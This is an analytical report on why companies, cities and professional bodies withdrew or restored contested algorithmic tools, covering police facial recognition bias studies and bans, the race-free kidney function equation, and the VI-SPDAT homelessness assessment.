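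Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will occur, and it allows software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives West Midlands Police's model for predicting knife crime as a British example of a deployed system. The paper found little research on the accuracy of predictive maps, and the existing research suggested that their accuracy may be low.

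## Why did companies and cities withdraw from police facial recognition in 2019 and 2020?

Companies and cities withdrew from facial recognition publicly and within a short period, whereas the exits from predictive policing were quiet. Several of the organisations that withdrew had little to give up. Over four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on selling the technology. By then critics had been gathering evidence against it for more than two years, and a few cities had already banned it.

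### What the early tests found

The most famous evidence comes from *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Strictly speaking, this is not facial recognition. They collected official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist made the final classification of each person's skin type. In April and May 2017 they ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software misclassified.

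| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the sample but at least 61% of each product's errors. To check whether worse photos from the African parliaments explained this, Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the photos were good and the members had a wide range of skin types. There, Microsoft's product misclassified only darker-skinned women, and it got 24% of them wrong.

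But guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising them, and a program could match faces well even if it guessed gender very badly. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that people had widely cited studies of gender guessing as evidence against facial recognition, which those studies never tested.

Three researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. The rate of false negatives, in which an algorithm fails to match two photos of the same person, usually differed between demographic groups by a factor of less than three. The rate of false positives, in which an algorithm wrongly matches photos of two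 different people, often differed by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100.

False positives were generally most common for people born in East Asia and in West and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. In American mugshots, the rate was highest for American Indians and also elevated for black and Asian people. False positives were two to five times as common for women as for men. But several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the photos used in training matter. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

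A gap of this kind can matter a great deal when a program searches a large database. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If police search for someone who isn't among the 100,000 people in their database, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 10%. With a false match rate ten times as high, the chance is about 63%. (This assumes that everyone in the database is from the same group as the person in the photo, and that the program compares the photo with each face separately, which some don't.)

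In police investigations, however, the program often returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for every search, whether or not the right person is among them. Grother and colleagues pointed out that the gap in false positives is then immaterial, because every search produces a list. The outcome depends on how well a person picks from that list, and the research they cited raised doubts about how well people do this. The NIST results were therefore better evidence against live cameras that raise alerts automatically than against the searches detectives run after a crime.

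### The vendors' objections

Amazon fought its critics hardest. In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's product, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with a collection of mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members, disproportionately people of colour. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts the argument that followed. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default match threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for police, and that the racial mix of the mugshots could have skewed the result. The ACLU replied that the product was dangerous because it was inaccurate at its default setting and came with little guidance on how to use it.

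A fair test of police use should apply the setting recommended for police, but departments were free to keep the default.

Amazon also disputed a 2019 audit by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, which found that Rekognition mistook darker-skinned women for men. According to TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*, Amazon never conceded that its software was racially biased.

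The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, argued in February 2020 that NIST's tests confirmed the technology worked "far more effectively across racial and other demographic groups" than had been widely reported. That is a fair description of the best algorithms, but it is less reassuring for a city whose police have bought one of the others. NIST also had not tested any images from surveillance video.

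### How error rates stand now

The 2018 and 2019 figures are out of date. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best error rate for searching mugshots fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. In a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, the top system missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches and produced a false match about once in 300.

The gaps between groups have proved harder to reduce. Among the ten best systems for comparing two photos, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a leading vendor, told the federation that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. In September 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) still described the disparities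 as persistent.

A large ratio between two tiny error rates may not matter to someone unlocking a phone. It matters more with poor images, which produce many more errors. There is no good measure of how large the gaps between error rates are on surveillance footage.

Police may also be running old software. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the program that UK police use to search about 19 million custody photos. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the tested version dated from 2020 and that the vendor had updated the program several times since. At a lower threshold, false positive rates were 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The rate for black women was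 9.9%. The Home Office announced in its *Summary* (2025) that it had bought a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups.

### The cities mostly banned it in advance

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed that year. In 2020 Boston did the same, Santa Cruz included facial recognition in its ban on predictive policing, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses that serve the public. New Orleans passed its ban in December.

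Few of these cities' police departments were making much use of facial recognition when it was banned. San Francisco's police had tested the software on booking photos but said they had stopped in 2017. Boston's police said they didn't use it. Most of these bans therefore count as new opposition rather than withdrawn support. In San Francisco, it is probably most accurate to say that the police quietly stopped using the software and the city's legislators came out against it two years later.

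New Orleans is the clearest exception. Its police had been using facial recognition through state and federal partners, so the city's ban was a full reversal, though it did not last.

Police statements that they had never used facial recognition deserve some caution, because an officer can sign up for a free trial or ask another agency to run a search, and the city council may never hear about it.

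Police forces that relied on facial recognition tended to keep it. New York's police made 2,878 arrests using it in the first five years, and the city did not ban it. Detroit's police commissioners responded to protests in September 2019 by limiting its use to violent crimes and home invasions. The early bans therefore indicate where opponents were strong and police had little to lose, but they are weak evidence that users had become disillusioned.

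### What the companies stopped

Axon, the leading American maker of police body cameras, acted a year before the others. In June 2019 it accepted its ethics board's advice not to put face matching on its cameras, because the board considered the technology too unreliable. Axon had considered such a product but had never sold one, and it did not rule one out. Johnson and colleagues would count this as abandonment, but it was not a reversal.

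IBM went furthest in June 2020, withdrawing its general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software with no end date. It had sold facial analysis as part of its Watson Visual Recognition service, one of the products tested in *Gender Shades*. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five Democrats in Congress that the company "no longer offers" the software (letter reprinted in Bernoff, *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*).

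In the letter, Krishna was more cautious about police use than about IBM's own products. He opposed any use of the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, but on ordinary policing he asked only for a "national dialogue" on "whether and how" to use it. He asked Congress to do much more about police misconduct, including creating a federal registry of it and changing the legal immunity that protects officers from lawsuits. He also wanted vendors and users to test police AI for bias and have the tests audited.

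IBM also kept supporting existing customers, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Its reversal was partial because it gave up the product but moved only to a neutral position on police use.

Amazon followed on 10 June. It had sold Rekognition to police, including a sheriff's office in Oregon, and had defended such sales for years. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company suspended police use for a year but let organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children continue using it. Amazon hoped a year would give Congress enough time "to implement appropriate rules", but it didn't propose any or explain whether "police" included federal agencies. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* called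 the decision a reversal. Under the definitions used here it was a partial one, because a company that pauses sales while waiting for regulation still expects to sell.

A day later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". But Microsoft had no such customers at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), and Smith had been asking for legislation for two years. The Hill's *Microsoft will not sell facial recognition tech to police without federal law* reports that Smith described the pledge as consistent with past policy.

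FedScoop reported that he gave no firm answer when an interviewer asked about federal law enforcement. He promised only that Microsoft wouldn't provide the technology where it would lead to bias against minorities and women. Microsoft's pledge doesn't fit any of the categories of reversal, because the company supported regulated police use both before and after June 2020, although the pledge made the company's conditions firmer and more public.

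On 30 June the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, called for "an immediate suspension" of facial recognition by both governments and companies wherever it would foreseeably harm people's rights. The committee's chair, James Hendler, thought the technology had "a bright future" but was "not yet reliably unbiased enough" for decisions about someone's liberty (ACM, 2020). The committee had not previously endorsed police use, so this was new opposition, and it was conditional because Hendler wanted a pause until proper controls were in place. The privacy group EPIC backed a bill in Congress that would have barred federal agencies from using the technology.

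### The case for keeping it

Police and vendors had a reasonable case against withdrawal, because facial recognition can supply a lead when there is no other. Besides the New York arrests, the Federation of American Scientists lists trafficking cases in the United States and almost 3,000 missing children whom police in New Delhi identified. These are all successes, so they don't show how many of these people police would have found anyway, or how many innocent people they questioned. Still, Amazon exempted groups that search for missing children when it suspended police use, which suggests that it took the benefits seriously.

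Another argument is that the software only suggests candidates. British police, for example, treat matches as intelligence rather than evidence, and a trained operator and an investigator are both supposed to check them. Without the software, police often rely on a witness or an officer looking at a blurry photo, and the software is frequently more accurate than people.

This argument is persuasive if police follow the procedure. Police in the St. Louis area arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after the software searched a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail for a crime he did not commit. By March 2026, there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken matches, mostly of black people, and that count may already be too low. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*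 (McConvey, 2026) describes police in Florida who treated candidate matches as sufficient grounds for an arrest.

Police may also prefer a less accurate setting. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that British forces successfully opposed a change meant to reduce bias, because it gave them fewer potential suspects. A detective with no other leads may well prefer a long list with some wrong names to an empty one, even though this harms the people wrongly listed.

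Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that if every responsible company left the market, police would buy from less scrupulous ones. He was partly right, since specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI kept selling. The argument was also convenient for Microsoft, which wanted a national law that would bind its competitors too.

### Why June 2020?

The evidence alone can't explain why three companies acted within four days. *Gender Shades* was more than two years old, and the NIST results had been out for six months. The first publicly known wrongful arrest, Robert Williams's in Detroit, made the news on 24 June, after all three announcements. Amazon was still disputing the research on its product. If it had changed its mind about the software's accuracy, it would probably have said so, or at least required the 99% confidence threshold it had recommended.

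The killing of George Floyd on 25 May, and the protests that followed, fit the timing much better. Krishna named Floyd in his letter. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* quotes an advocate who credited years of pressure from civil society groups and investors. Amazon's shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition as recently as 27 May, but the company did not suspend police use until two weeks later, when the protests had spread across the country.

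The protests led to two other pressures. On 8 June, the day of IBM's letter, Democrats in Congress introduced a police reform bill that included limits on facial recognition in body camera footage (BloombergQuint, *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police*). Amazon said Congress appeared ready to act, and a company that expects regulation has good reason to look cooperative. The companies were also watching one another. Bekker (2020) reports that the moves by IBM and Amazon led critics to press Microsoft to take a public step as well.

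The protests can't explain why San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley and Axon acted in 2019, when the research and local campaigns were the main pressures. The research also helps to explain why companies responded to the protests by withdrawing from facial recognition rather than from other police technology. Krishna even encouraged the use of body cameras and data analytics in his letter. Facial recognition was the product with well-known figures on racial bias, and some of the worst were for IBM.

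The companies that acted were probably those with little business to lose. None of the three disclosed what it expected to lose, so this is an inference from how little they gave up. Microsoft had no police customers to lose, IBM kept supporting its existing clients, and Amazon stopped for only a year. All three made nearly all their money elsewhere and had reputations to protect with employees and other customers. Bernoff, who admired IBM's letter, thought the letter would lose IBM some business but win it allies in government.

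Giving up police sales would have cost the companies about as little in 2019, so the low cost doesn't explain why they withdrew in 2020. But it does make their announcements weaker evidence of what they believed. A vendor might give up a minor product during a national protest whether or not it had changed its mind about the technology. A better test is whether it still refuses to sell after the protests have ended and a police department wants to buy.

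## Why were some facial recognition bans undone?

States and cities began undoing bans on police facial recognition in 2022, when violent crime was up and the protests of 2020 were over. New Orleans and Virginia replaced their bans with rules that year, and California let a moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expire. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* pointed to the surge in crime and more lobbying by the technology's developers. Both probably mattered, but so did how legislators had written the bans and what opponents proposed instead.

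### New Orleans lifts its ban

The New Orleans council passed its ban 6 to 1 in December 2020, a month after the local news site The Lens revealed that police had been using facial recognition while denying it. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he hadn't known they were using it. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020), the ordinance also banned predictive policing, devices that imitate phone towers to collect data from calls, and software that tracks people by traits such as clothing.

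The ban had weak support from the start. Councilman Jason Williams drafted it with a campaign group, Eye on Surveillance, but at the police's request he removed the requirements for annual reports and council approval of new technology. He and another council member, Helena Moreno, defended the ban partly as a stopgap until the city had a proper policy or the technology improved.

Murders were then at their lowest in decades, but in the first half of 2022 there were 145, more per head than in any other American city. Mayor LaToya Cantrell's administration wrote an ordinance to loosen the ban, as Ferguson had wanted since it took effect, and the NOLA Coalition, an alliance of more than a hundred businesses and local groups, campaigned for the change. Williams, who had by then become district attorney, told the council that facial recognition "could be an amazing tool", according to Verite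 News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). The murder rate had risen, and he also had more use for leads as a prosecutor than he'd had as a councilman.

The mayor's first version did badly because it was so broad. It would have given surveillance powers to "the City or any City official", and members worried that managers would use them to spy on employees. The Lens counted three sponsors among the seven members and three who opposed the text as written but were open to something much narrower. The seventh, Joe Giarrusso, saw "red flags" in the breadth of the powers.

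Councilman Eugene Green returned with a version that let only the police request facial recognition, and only for a list of violent crimes. Insurance Journal counted 39 crimes on the list. The new version kept the bans on predictive policing and on tracking people by their traits. Giarrusso voted for it, and it passed 4 to 2 on 21 July 2022. Moreno, who opposed it, was absent with COVID symptoms.

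Under the new policy, investigators had to exhaust other ways of identifying a suspect and get a supervisor's approval before a state analysis centre ran the search. Moreno and the two members who had voted no also wanted a judge to approve each request. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) describes how the criminal court judges objected that they didn't know enough about the technology, so the council dropped that requirement and then passed further safeguards by 6 votes to 0 in August. These included quarterly reports on how often police used the tool and whether arrests followed.

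The police argued from individual cases. Sergeant David Barnes told the council about a suspected serial rapist whose image police had obtained during the ban. DNA identified the man much later, after another abduction and rape, according to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). Nobody can know whether a facial recognition search would have found him in time to prevent that attack. Barnes also admitted that he had no figures on how often police had used the tool before the ban or with what results, as Myers reported in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*.

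The results that followed were poor. Police used facial recognition 13 times between October 2022 and July 2023. They got possible identities in five cases, two of them incorrect, and arrested no one the software had matched. A federal audit covering 2023 found 19 requests and one useful match, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Several investigators said the delays and poor results had made them reluctant to request more searches.

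### Project NOLA's live alerts

Some officers had a faster option in Project NOLA, a nonprofit that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009. It runs more than 5,000 cameras on private property. About 200 of them can compare passing faces with a list of roughly 250 people, according to WWNO's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Lagarde decides who is on the list. When a camera found a match, an app sent officers the person's name and location.

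The city had no contract with Project NOLA, and its 2022 rules did not allow police to use facial recognition for general surveillance. The Washington Post, which exposed the arrangement in May 2025, linked the alerts to dozens of arrests. Officers probably preferred the private system because the regulated one was slow and had produced almost nothing.

Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts in April 2025, after a captain raised concerns and the Post began asking for records. She doubted the alerts were legal, but thought live recognition was valuable and wanted the city to run its own system. Green and Oliver Thomas, who had both voted to lift the ban in 2022, proposed an ordinance to authorise live use, with new rules and reporting requirements.

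Thomas, by then a candidate for mayor, withdrew the ordinance in August. His campaign told Axios that the ordinance needed further study and mentioned a new state law on immigration enforcement (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said the plan for a city-run system had stalled for a similar reason: fear that state or federal agencies would take it over. Agaro argued in EPIC's *Project Dystopia* (2025) that police who had ignored modest limits should not get wider powers.

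The pause was probably incomplete. Lagarde kept sending matches to state and federal agencies, and he told WWNO that he still gave city police "unsolicited" tips. In late 2025 he restored officers' remote access to his cameras, which he had cut off in a separate dispute over leaked footage. But Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that the live face alerts stayed off.

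Emails that a privacy researcher obtained show that in November 2025 officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects to find. The department dismissed a complaint about this, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, presumes that the practice continues. That is plausible, but the researcher has received no records from after November.

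Moreno is now mayor. On 31 August 2026 the city announced it would not apply to the Model Cities Initiative, a $300 million federal programme that pays for police technology in exchange for help with deportations and other federal priorities. *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that the city was short of money and had seriously considered applying. But turning down a grant is easier than restoring a ban, and there is no public sign that the council has voted to restore the 2020 ban or to authorise live alerts.

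### Virginia and California

Virginia's ban stopped local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition without the legislature's permission. It took effect in July 2021, and legislators voted to replace it eight months later. Several told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2022), that they had always seen the ban as temporary. They also cited crimes in which police might have used the software, including a series of murders and a killing at a cash machine.

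The new law allowed 14 uses, such as identifying a suspect, a victim or a body. It required software with at least 98% accuracy in NIST's tests, prohibited live tracking, and barred police from citing a match in a warrant application. It also covered the state police, whom the ban had not covered. This let supporters present the bill as tightening the rules. Its House sponsor, Jay Leftwich, asked, "Do you want them to use it with guardrails or not?" (Security Industry Association, *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean*, 2022).

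In *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), the ACLU of Virginia and five other groups replied that they opposed any police use of facial recognition in principle and did not trust vendors' test data. Opponents included both Republicans and Democrats, and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity also had concerns.

After Virginia's legislature restored its support for facial recognition, few police departments seem to have wanted the technology enough to pay for it. No police department reported using it in 2023 or 2024, and the state police stopped in March 2024. The state then surveyed its local and campus departments, and 151 of the 154 with usable answers said they had not used it. Most had never considered it, usually because they lacked money or because the idea had not come up. Only eight blamed the state's policy or reporting requirements (Virginia Department of Criminal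 Justice Services, *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies*, 2025). The survey could miss officers who used the software informally, as some did in New Orleans.

California's moratorium on facial recognition in body cameras ended because its supporters narrowly failed to renew it. Senator Steven Bradford first proposed making it permanent, then settled for a three-year extension. Senators voted 19 to 9 for the bill on 26 May 2022, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1038* (2022). Voice of San Diego reports that this was two votes short of passing, and the moratorium expired on 1 January 2023.

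A second attempt in 2023 also failed, although the technical case for a moratorium was still good. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1034* cites a test in which error rates reached 100% when the person wearing the camera was moving. The committee cut the proposed moratorium from ten years to three because the technology might improve quickly, but the shorter version still did not become law.

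### The companies after 2020

Bradford's *SB 1038 Fact Sheet* cited the refusals by Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Axon as support for a permanent ban. The companies have since diverged. Amazon and Microsoft kept their restrictions after the protests ended, at least in their public policies. Amazon extended its one-year pause indefinitely in May 2021. Microsoft continued to refuse to sell facial recognition to American police departments, and added a similar restriction to its Azure OpenAI service in 2024.

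In 2023, IBM signed a contract to build the British government a biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. This looks like a partial return to facial recognition, although IBM could say that it had only given up "general-purpose" software.

In 2019, Axon promised to keep facial recognition off its body cameras "for the foreseeable future", in the words of the ACLU's *California Senate Votes to Block Face Recognition on Police Body Cameras*. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon had never sold such a product before, so it was not returning to an earlier practice, but the test shows how weak a promise can be when it has no end date and no outside enforcement.

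Police can also buy facial recognition without deciding to use it. In August 2026, Dallas police were buying more AI cameras with facial recognition built in but said they did not plan to use it (Wood, 2026, *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*). A future police chief could change that policy without buying anything new.

### Which explanations hold up?

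Rising crime explains the timing in New Orleans well, but not what happened afterwards. The city had 266 murders in 2022 and 121 in 2025, including 14 people killed in an attack on New Year's Day, according to PBS News' *Violent crime fell in 2025 for a third straight year*. By 25 June 2026 there had been only 38 that year, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Remarkable NOPD shifts strategic gears amid historic drop in violent crime*. Support for facial recognition did not simply follow the murder rate. The 2022 permission stayed, and in 2025 its supporters tried to extend it to live use. Kirkpatrick pointed to a jailbreak that May in which the technology had helped to identify one of the escaped prisoners. A tool approved because of fear of crime can therefore stay in use after crime falls, unless a separate campaign gets it removed.

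The fall in murders doesn't show that the repeal worked either. Police made too few official searches to have had much effect, and murders kept falling after Kirkpatrick paused the live alerts.

Passing by a large majority did not protect a ban from being undone. In Virginia, the House accepted the governor's version of the ban by 99 votes to 1 and the Senate accepted it unanimously, according to Government Technology. A near-unanimous vote may just mean that nobody had thought hard about the drawbacks. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, complained that the ban had passed quickly and with little review, and it was probably right about that.

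The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. The association promoted rules instead of bans and cited a poll in which 75% of Virginians approved of police use of facial recognition. EPIC (2022) and a coalition led by the campaign group Fight for the Future urged New Orleans to keep its ban, arguing that the technology had not been shown to affect crime. But the mayor, the police and local businesses had their own reasons to want the ban lifted, so vendors' lobbying may have made little difference there.

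Expiry clauses clearly make bans easier to undo. Opponents in New Orleans and Virginia needed a majority to end the bans there, but California's moratorium was due to expire, so its supporters needed a majority to keep it. Senators split 19–9 in its favour, but those who didn't vote helped to end it. The same split would have been more than enough to protect a permanent moratorium.

The offer of regulated use seems to have been the most effective argument in 2022. In New Orleans, Giarrusso objected to the broad ordinance but cast the deciding vote for the narrow one. In Virginia, rules for the state police gave people who worried about surveillance a reason to vote for repeal. But the offer isn't always enough. The 2025 live-recognition ordinance also included oversight and reporting rules, but stalled amid public criticism and worries about immigration enforcement, which city rules might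 not be able to restrain.

Narrow exemptions may help explain why some bans lasted. Vermont's 2020 ban turned out to block software for examining seized evidence of child sexual exploitation, so legislators exempted that software the next year and kept the rest of the ban. Minneapolis exempted its child sex crimes unit from the start. Both exemptions removed the case that a defender of the ban would find hardest to answer. Bans on live use have also been more durable. Agaro listed Vermont, Virginia, Maryland, Montana, Utah and Maine as states that prohibited indiscriminate live recognition in 2025, and some of these states let police run searches after a crime.

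A ban is probably also more likely to be undone if police already relied on the tool. Detectives in New Orleans and Northern Virginia had used facial recognition before the bans and could describe cases where they wanted it afterward. Few American departments have ever had live facial recognition, so fewer officers would have a reason to campaign against a ban on it.

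## What happens when a tool's own makers or a profession withdraw it?

When the Pretrial Justice Institute turned against risk scores, courts could keep using them, because the institute had only recommended them. Some organisations have more control over a tool, either because they built it or because its users follow their guidance. But even a maker can find it hard to withdraw its own tool if users have no replacement.

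### A new kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly requires an infusion, so laboratories usually estimate it with equations based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing. The equations also use age and sex, and from 1999 the standard American ones used race. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, the first widely used equation raised the estimate for Black patients by 21.2%, and its successor raised it by 15.9%.

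For a man whose creatinine, *C*, is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation was:

GFR = 141 × (*C* ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age (× 1.159 if Black)

The 2021 equation is:

GFR = 142 × (*C* ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the old equation gives 141 × 0.187 × 0.680, or about 17.9, if he is white. If he is Black, it multiplies this by 1.159 and gives 20.8. The new equation gives 142 × 0.189 × 0.710, or about 19.1, whatever his race.

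The difference matters because Americans who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant only when their GFR falls to 20. Under the old equation, the white man qualified but the Black man with the same blood test did not. Both qualify under the new one, though the white man's kidneys now look slightly healthier than before because the developers refitted the whole equation instead of just deleting the race term.

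The makers of the 1999 equation justified its race adjustment by saying that Black people have more muscle on average. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call this a misconception in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. They credit the early objections to scholars in medicine, sociology, anthropology and epidemiology, who argued that race is a social category and that the adjustment could delay Black patients' access to specialists and transplants. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that several American organisations began to reconsider the adjustment in 2019, so the protests of 2020 may have sped up the process but did not start it.

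In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation, a patient charity, and the American Society of Nephrology, the kidney specialists' professional body, set up a joint task force. It compared 26 ways of estimating GFR, a measure of kidney function, over ten months and heard from patients, trainees and clinicians. Some thought dropping race would be an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought a yes-or-no question about race had never been scientific. In 2021 the task force recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new equation that omitted race, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*.

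This looks much more like the learning that the advocacy coalition framework describes than anything in the pretrial dispute does. The two sides had a respected forum and could check every equation against directly measured GFR. The pretrial dispute had no such standard, because arrest records were themselves disputed.

The task force also had a substitute in the 2021 equation, which came from the same research group as the 2009 one. Both equations used the same blood test and gave the same kind of number, so a laboratory mostly had to change its software.

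Even so, adoption took time. The two societies could influence laboratories but could not order them to switch. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, reports that 30% of laboratories had switched by March 2022. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* reports that 65.8% of surveyed laboratories had done so by 2023. About a third had still not made a cheap change that their own profession had told them to make immediately.

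The national transplant network could give orders to transplant centres, and it made the new equation compulsory from 27 July 2022, at first only for new registrations, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. From January 2023, centres also had a year to find Black patients already on the list whom the old equation had held back, and to apply to restore their lost waiting time.

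At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found 274 patients who were candidates for a correction, but only 109 received one. Those patients were credited with an average of 2.7 more years of waiting time, with a median of 1.7 and a maximum of 21. By July 2024, 27 of them had received a kidney. Another 104 candidates got no correction because the centre could not find an old blood test that proved their case. Some had probably been tested elsewhere, since emergency departments and commercial laboratories keep their own records. Other hospitals have reported success rates of 26% and 54%.

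Obayemi and colleagues believe the corrections undoubtedly saved Black patients' lives. The corrections probably did, but the number of donated kidneys did not increase, so some other patients will have waited longer.

### What the new equation costs

The best objection to the change applies whether or not muscle explains why Black patients might have more creatinine on average at the same true GFR. If they do have more, an equation that ignores the difference will make them look sicker than they are. Williams argues that the old formula led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. He cites a projection that the new one will remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. Some of them may miss early treatment, though others will be spared an unnecessary diagnosis.

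Accuracy studies give some support for this. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, notes that the 2021 equation tends to underestimate GFR in Black people and slightly overestimate it in everyone else, for whom the 2009 equation was more accurate. Europe's federation of laboratory medicine has kept the 2009 equation without its race adjustment.

*Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a large English study published in January 2026, found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. But removing the race adjustment from the older equations did not make them significantly less accurate for Black patients, which is evidence against the idea that the adjustment was essential. The study found no evidence that the accuracy of equations that included cystatin C, a protein in the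 blood, differed between ethnic groups. Adding a cystatin C test may work better than either creatinine equation.

For most people, the choice of equation does not change their diagnosis. In *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, a European study, the old and new equations agreed about who had kidney disease in roughly 99% of cases. Those who gain or lose are near a threshold, like the man in the example.

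### OrgCode gives up its homelessness score

American communities that receive federal homelessness money must use a standard assessment to decide who gets scarce housing first. Many chose the VI-SPDAT, a survey about a person's health, income and history of homelessness that produces a score from 0 to 17, with higher scores meaning greater vulnerability. OrgCode, a consulting firm, and the nonprofit Community Solutions released it in 2013 for a campaign to house people living on the streets. It was free, and it spread quickly once communities needed a tool to satisfy the federal rules.

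C4 Innovations (2019) examined VI-SPDAT scores from four communities to see whether white people were more likely to get priority for permanent housing. Hennepin County (2020) reported that they were, quoting the finding that the tool "unfairly favors white people over people of color". On 3 March 2020, the leadership group for the housing queue in the county, which includes Minneapolis, voted to drop the tool. Members were also worried that its questions traumatised people. They had no replacement ready and planned to look for one.

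OrgCode took nine months longer. In December 2020, its *The Time Seems Right* proposed putting the tool to rest, but "not right away". The writer would no longer promote or defend the tool, but expected communities to need it for another year or two because the system "may come to a grinding halt" if everyone stopped using it at the same time. This was a partial reversal by the definitions used here, because OrgCode moved to neutrality and told communities they could use any tool they wanted.

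In a later message, OrgCode acknowledged that it had never designed the survey with racial or gender equity in mind, but blamed communities for much of what had gone wrong. They were supposed to use the score to decide whom to assess more fully, and many treated it as the decision itself. OrgCode also said that few had adopted a new version, released in spring 2020 to address earlier complaints. This account is partly self-serving, but a maker who gives a tool away has little control over how people use it, and people also treated Chicago's list of likely shooting victims and some pretrial scores as decisions.

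The firm had considered ending the tool before releasing that version, but advisers urged it to wait because so many communities had built their housing systems around the score. Reformers in kidney medicine could fix their equation by taking race out, but the VI-SPDAT had no race term to remove. The firm said it had tried to include race and gender among the criteria but was told that this would break fair housing law.

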